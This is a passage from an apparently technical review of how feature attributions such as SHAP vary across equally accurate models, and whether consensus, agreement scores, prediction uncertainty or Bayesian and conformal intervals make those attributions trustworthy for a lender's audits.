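Averaging attributions can reverse a consensus ranking that holds in every model. If feature A has attributions of +5 and −5 in two models and feature B has +3 in both, A has the larger magnitude in each model, but the averages are 0 for A and 3 for B. Laberge and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when each feature's attribution has the same sign in every model.

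They tested the method with SHAP and integrated gradients on two regression datasets, one of them house prices. For each, they trained about 1,000 networks and kept those that predicted better than a random forest. The consensus still ordered many features, but it did not support much of the order given by the averages. They take this as a reason to distrust averaging, which goes too far. A single network with a different order is enough to remove a statement from the consensus, so an order that the average shares with 999 of 1,000 networks would still count as unsupported.

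Lowering the requirement to 95% of models would avoid such vetoes, but the result might no longer be a consistent order. If 95% of models rank A above B and 95% rank B above C, as few as 90% may rank A above C. The rule would then keep the first two statements and drop the third.

### Training members to agree

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, try to remove the disagreement during training. They train ten networks together with a classifier that learns to identify which network produced a given SHAP explanation. Each network's loss is its prediction error minus a multiple of the classifier's error, so the loss is lower when the classifier cannot tell the explanations apart. The final model averages the networks' outputs.

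They tested this on six medical and biological tasks, using the consistency score from their earlier work, which is 100% if a classifier cannot tell two retrained models apart. Results for four of the tasks were:

| Task | Consistency, single network | Consistency, trained to agree | Accuracy, single network | Accuracy, trained to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 12% | 45% | 91.8% | 87.4% |
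| Diabetes | 59% | 94% | 83.1% | 72.3% |
| Type of DNA | 34% | 56% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Biological kingdom | 22% | 29% | 85.3% | 89.1% |

Watson and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as slight and worth the gain in consistency. For diabetes, however, accuracy fell by almost 11 points, so the networks trained to agree were no longer close to the originals in accuracy. Watson and colleagues also acknowledge that the method has a degenerate solution. If every feature always has the same importance, the classifier can learn nothing, but the networks would then have to give every patient the same answer.

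The training also did not make individual members more reproducible. Watson and colleagues tested this by using one randomly chosen member from each ensemble instead of the average. Consistency was 14% for breast cancer, about the same as for ordinary networks, and 26% for diabetes, compared with 59% for ordinary networks. This may be because the members of an ensemble learn to agree on an explanation that differs from one training run to the next.

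## Does a stable attribution deserve trust?

An auditor who finds that 95 of 100 near-equal models give income the same sign will be tempted to conclude that the sign is right. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The members are a fair sample of the near-equal models.
2. They agree about a feature's attribution.
3. They would be unlikely to agree if the attribution were wrong.
4. So the attribution is probably right.

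How much trust a stable attribution deserves depends on how often the ensemble members would agree on a wrong one. Suppose an auditor initially thinks an attribution is 50% likely to be right, and the members agree 95% of the time when it is. If they agree only 10% of the time when it is wrong, their agreement raises the probability that it is right to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or 90%. If they agree 80% of the time when it is wrong, perhaps because they share a flaw, the probability rises only to 54%.

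Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, treat stability as a prerequisite for reliability, and as a practical proxy for it because the true interpretation can rarely be observed. An interpretation that changes dramatically under small changes to the data or model is unlikely to be reliable, but a stable one may still be unreliable. They also found that global interpretations of tabular data were notably less stable than predictions, and that accuracy had no association with stability. An auditor therefore has to measure agreement between members' attributions directly, with enough members to rule out chance.

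### What "right" can mean

| True to | Example of a claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed model | Income added 12 points to this model's prediction | An accurate attribution for that one model |
| Most good models | Most equally good models would give income a positive attribution | Agreement across a fair sample of models |
| The world | Applicants with low incomes default more often, or default because of their incomes | Data on applicants and, for the second claim, causal assumptions |

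Agreement between members is direct evidence only for the claim about most good models. An unstable attribution can describe its own model exactly. Exact SHAP values for trees, for example, have no sampling noise, however much they differ between models. If the lender deploys member 1, income added 12 points to that model's prediction, whatever the attributions for the other four members are. An applicant may fairly object that the reason depends on which model the lender chose, but this instability doesn't make the attribution false.

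An attribution can also be stable but wrong about the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare the two ways of filling in unknown features described earlier: interventional, which ignores the known features, and observational, which takes them into account. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality without using body mass index. The index still received observational attributions because it correlates with features the model uses. Retrained copies would probably agree on those attributions, yet changing only a person's body mass index would not change any copy's prediction.

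Chen and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. In their loan example, they replaced an applicant's features with average values, starting with the highest-ranked feature. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with interventional rankings. This was almost bound to happen with their linear model, because the interventional attribution is exactly the change in log-odds that the replacement causes.

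In one simulation, a drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the fitted model was a lasso, a linear model that sets many weights to zero. Observational rankings found more of the 40 genes than interventional rankings did. A lasso tends to keep only some of a group of correlated genes, and interventional attributions are zero for the genes it drops. Refitting the lasso to the same data would normally select the same genes again, so its attributions could be perfectly stable across reruns and still miss relevant genes.

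### Models of one class are not a fair sample

A lender that retrains only boosted trees samples one part of the set of near-equal models. Thackshanaramana compared attributions within and between classes of model, using inputs for which the models predicted the same outcome:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.72 | 10% |
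| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 | 40% |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.51 | 49% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 47% |

Trees agree well with other trees, and linear models with other linear models, so a test within either class would miss most of the disagreement. Neural networks agree with each other barely more than they do with models from other classes, which does not fit the paper's claim that the class of model determines the explanation. Thackshanaramana suggests that randomness in training causes this and acknowledges it as a limitation.

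XGBoost and logistic regression predicted the same income bracket for each of 200 people in a census dataset, but the models' top three features differed for 99.5% of those people. XGBoost consistently ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression ranked education, sex and age highest. A fairness audit could therefore flag sex as a reason for a prediction under logistic regression but not under XGBoost.

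"The same prediction" here means only the same predicted class, so two models that give a person a 51% and a 99% chance of a high income count as agreeing. This weakens the paper's theorem that the attribution gap between model classes persists with any amount of data if the true relation contains an interaction. Given the same background data, models with identical outputs everywhere have identical SHAP values, even if they belong to different model classes. The gap persists because a linear model cannot represent the interaction. But with enough data, its probabilities would also be measurably worse than the trees', so the two models would no longer be near-equal.

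To find the inputs with unreliable explanations, Thackshanaramana proposes an agreement score, the average rank correlation over all pairs of k models:

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{m<n}\rho\bigl(\phi_m(x),\phi_n(x)\bigr)$$

An explanation that scores above 0.7 counts as stable enough to report with confidence. A score from 0.5 to 0.7 makes it tentative, and below 0.5 no single model's explanation should count as definitive. The lender's table scores exactly 0.7, which is the average over ten pairs of members. Four pairs rank all three features identically, for a correlation of 1 each, and six swap income and the debt ratio, for a correlation of 0.5 each.

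One test computed the score from four models and checked whether a fifth agreed with them. The fifth agreed 89.2% of the time when the score was above 0.7 and 34.1% when it was below 0.5. These figures may be optimistic because the cut-offs came from the same datasets. The score also depends on the mix of models. Four of the five models were tree-based, so six of the ten pairs compared two tree models. If the tree models agreed perfectly with each other, the score would exceed 0.7 as long as their correlation with logistic regression was above 0.25.

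The share of "good models" that agree on a feature's sign depends on how many models of each class are included, and nothing determines what those numbers should be. If ten forests give income a positive sign and ten logistic regressions give it a negative one, agreement is 50%. Adding 30 more forests with a positive sign raises agreement to 80% but adds no information about income. A lender can only report which classes it included and whether they agreed.

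### Agreement can come from a shared error

Ensemble members that share training data, an explanation method and background rows can also share mistakes. Hwang and colleagues found a clear example when they reran SHAP on fixed models, changing how they chose the 100 background rows. One option, K-Means, groups the training data into clusters and represents each by its centre, rounding every value to the nearest one observed for that feature, so the resulting rows may not match any real person.

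K-Means made the explanations very repeatable. Hwang and colleagues compared them with reference explanations that used all the training rows as background. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the reference in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. For the decision tree, the figure was 89% with K-Means but only 6% with randomly drawn rows, even though the random rows gave less repeatable explanations. The decision tree gives the clearest comparison because some of the neural networks' outputs also differed between the sampled and reference runs.

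For example, suppose a model predicts a 5% risk for applicants with up to two late payments and 45% for those with more. Of ten background applicants, eight have no late payments and two have five, so the average prediction is 13%. Their average number of late payments is 1, which rounds to the nearest observed value, 0, so the model predicts 5% for a single cluster centre. For an applicant with five late payments, the attribution is 45 − 13 = 32 points with all ten rows, but 45 − 5 = 40 points on every rerun with the centre.

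One can argue that 40 is not an error, because a Shapley value is always relative to a background and, as Hwang and colleagues point out, a compressed background defines a different target. K-Means would then give the correct value for a comparison with a set of representative applicants. This is mathematically sound, but it doesn't help a lender that uses K-Means as a substitute for all past applicants to save computation and describes the result as a comparison with them. Accepting the argument also means accepting that repeatability cannot show which comparison an explanation describes.

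The problem carries over to ensembles. If all members use the same cluster centres, the centres can shift every member's attributions in the same direction, and agreement between members will not reveal the shift. A common background is still sensible for comparing models, as long as the lender also checks some explanations against a much larger one.

### Prediction uncertainty as a substitute

Measuring agreement requires an explanation from every member, while measuring the spread of their predictions takes little computation. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose using the spread to decide which predictions to explain. For a random forest, they measure the spread as the variance of the predicted probability across the trees. They define stability as how little the ranking of features changes when they add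 noise to the input.

On three tabular datasets, explanations were most stable for the third of inputs with the lowest uncertainty, somewhat less stable for the middle third and much less stable for the highest third. This is better evidence than the paper's main correlations, which compare averages across noise levels. More noise tends to both raise uncertainty and make explanations less stable, so those correlations could be strong even if uncertainty did little to predict which individual explanations are stable.

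Mikriukov and colleagues also counted an explanation as stable if its rank correlation with the noise-free one (Kendall's τ) was at least 0.7. The shares for all inputs below follow from their precision and recall figures:

| Dataset | Stable, all inputs | Stable, least uncertain half | Stable, least uncertain tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64% | 73.5% | 93.2% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% | 100% |
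| Rice | 88% | 100% | 100% |

The filter works very well on the bean and rice data but only moderately on the wine data. Some of the gain may come from removing the noisiest inputs, since the test mixed ten noise levels and measured uncertainty after adding the noise. With a neural network and LIME on the wine data, keeping only the least uncertain 30% of inputs lowered average stability from 0.747 to 0.722.

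Hwang and colleagues found that confident predictions can also have unstable explanations. They compared confident predictions, with probabilities of at least 90% or at most 10%, to uncertain ones, with probabilities between 40% and 60%. The uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset the confident ones were less stable for several types of model. Alice's explanation changed from run to run even though the model gave her a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk.

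The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different kinds of uncertainty and changed different things. Mikriukov and colleagues measured disagreement between ensemble members and perturbed the input. Hwang and colleagues measured how close a probability was to 0 or 1 and redrew the background rows while keeping the model fixed. Suppose all the members predict a 3% risk for an applicant. Uncertainty is low by both measures, but new background rows can still reorder attributions that are small and nearly equal. Exact SHAP values for the same applicant might keep their order when the input changes slightly.

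Uncertainty about the outcome itself is a weaker guide. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) separates uncertainty due to noise in the data from uncertainty due to a lack of training data. On ten datasets, it correlates the noise part with how sharply SHAP values change near each input. The correlations were mostly positive but ranged from −0.31 to 0.68, depending on the dataset and the method of separating the two parts. With one method, leaving out the 30% of inputs with the most uncertainty due to a lack of training data raised the correlation on a wine dataset from −0.31 to 0.52, but with another method, leaving them out lowered the correlation on five of the ten datasets.

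Zhu and colleagues recommend withholding explanations when the model lacks data. A lender that must give reasons for a rejection cannot do that, but it could send the application to a person. Low uncertainty would not make the explanation safe either, since ensemble members can agree on a prediction and still disagree about the main reason, as in the lender's table. Prediction uncertainty can help a lender decide which applications to check first, but it cannot replace comparing the attributions.

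### Intervals for the best model's explanation

Agreement between trained models is also weak evidence about the best possible model, because a training procedure can make the same error every time. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park et al., 2023) shows this with simulated data in which the outcome depends on only one of two highly correlated features. Linear models fitted to 100 subsamples consistently underestimated that feature's importance. A penalty on squared weights, as in ridge regression, has this effect because two weights of 0.5 incur half the penalty of weights of 1 and 0 and predict almost equally well.

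In place of the spread between fitted models, Marx and colleagues construct a set C that contains the explanation of the best model, f*, with a chosen probability:

$$P\bigl(\phi(f^*) \in C\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

For a 95% guarantee, α is 0.05. They offer three methods. The frequentist one needs a margin ε such that, with 95% probability, every model's average loss on the data is within ε of its true expected loss. If $L_n$ is the loss on the data and L the expected loss, then for any other model f,

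$$L_n(f^*) \le L(f^*)+\varepsilon \le L(f)+\varepsilon \le L_n(f)+2\varepsilon$$

The middle step holds because the best model, f*, has the lowest expected loss, so its loss on the data is within 2ε of the minimum. The models within that bound form a Rashomon set whose tolerance is derived from theory. If every model in the set gives income a positive attribution, then with at least 95% probability the best model does too. This guarantee requires agreement across the whole set, not just a sample of it. In practice, the search for the most extreme explanations is approximate and can miss some, which makes the interval too narrow.

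The Bayesian method starts from a prior distribution over models, updates it with the data, draws models from the updated distribution and takes the middle 95% of their explanations. The conformal method avoids the update, which is often too hard to compute exactly. It draws models from the prior, simulates data from each, retrains on those data and records how far the new model's explanation is from that of the model that generated the data. It then uses the 95th percentile of these errors, with a small correction for the number of draws, as the margin around the explanation of the model trained on the real data.

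In simulations with 100 observations and two features correlated at 0.99, the results for a 95% target were:

| Method | Contains the true explanation | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fitted models | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

The fitted models' explanations spanned a narrow range that missed the true explanation about half the time, so an auditor who treated that range as a measure of accuracy would have been far too confident. The Bayesian and conformal intervals were about four times as wide, and the frequentist intervals were probably too wide to be useful.

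The better intervals depend on the prior. When the true weights averaged 1 and the prior had a mean of 0, the Bayesian intervals contained the true explanation only 75% of the time. The conformal intervals contained it 99% of the time, but their formal guarantee also requires the right prior. It is hard to choose a realistic prior for a neural network's weights.

All three methods also assume that the class of models includes one that gives the true probabilities. If it doesn't, the interval describes only the best model in the class, so a guarantee for linear models does not cover a forest. Even when the assumption holds, an explanation of the true distribution is generally not causal, as Marx and colleagues warn. A narrow interval for income would not show that raising an applicant's income makes default less likely.
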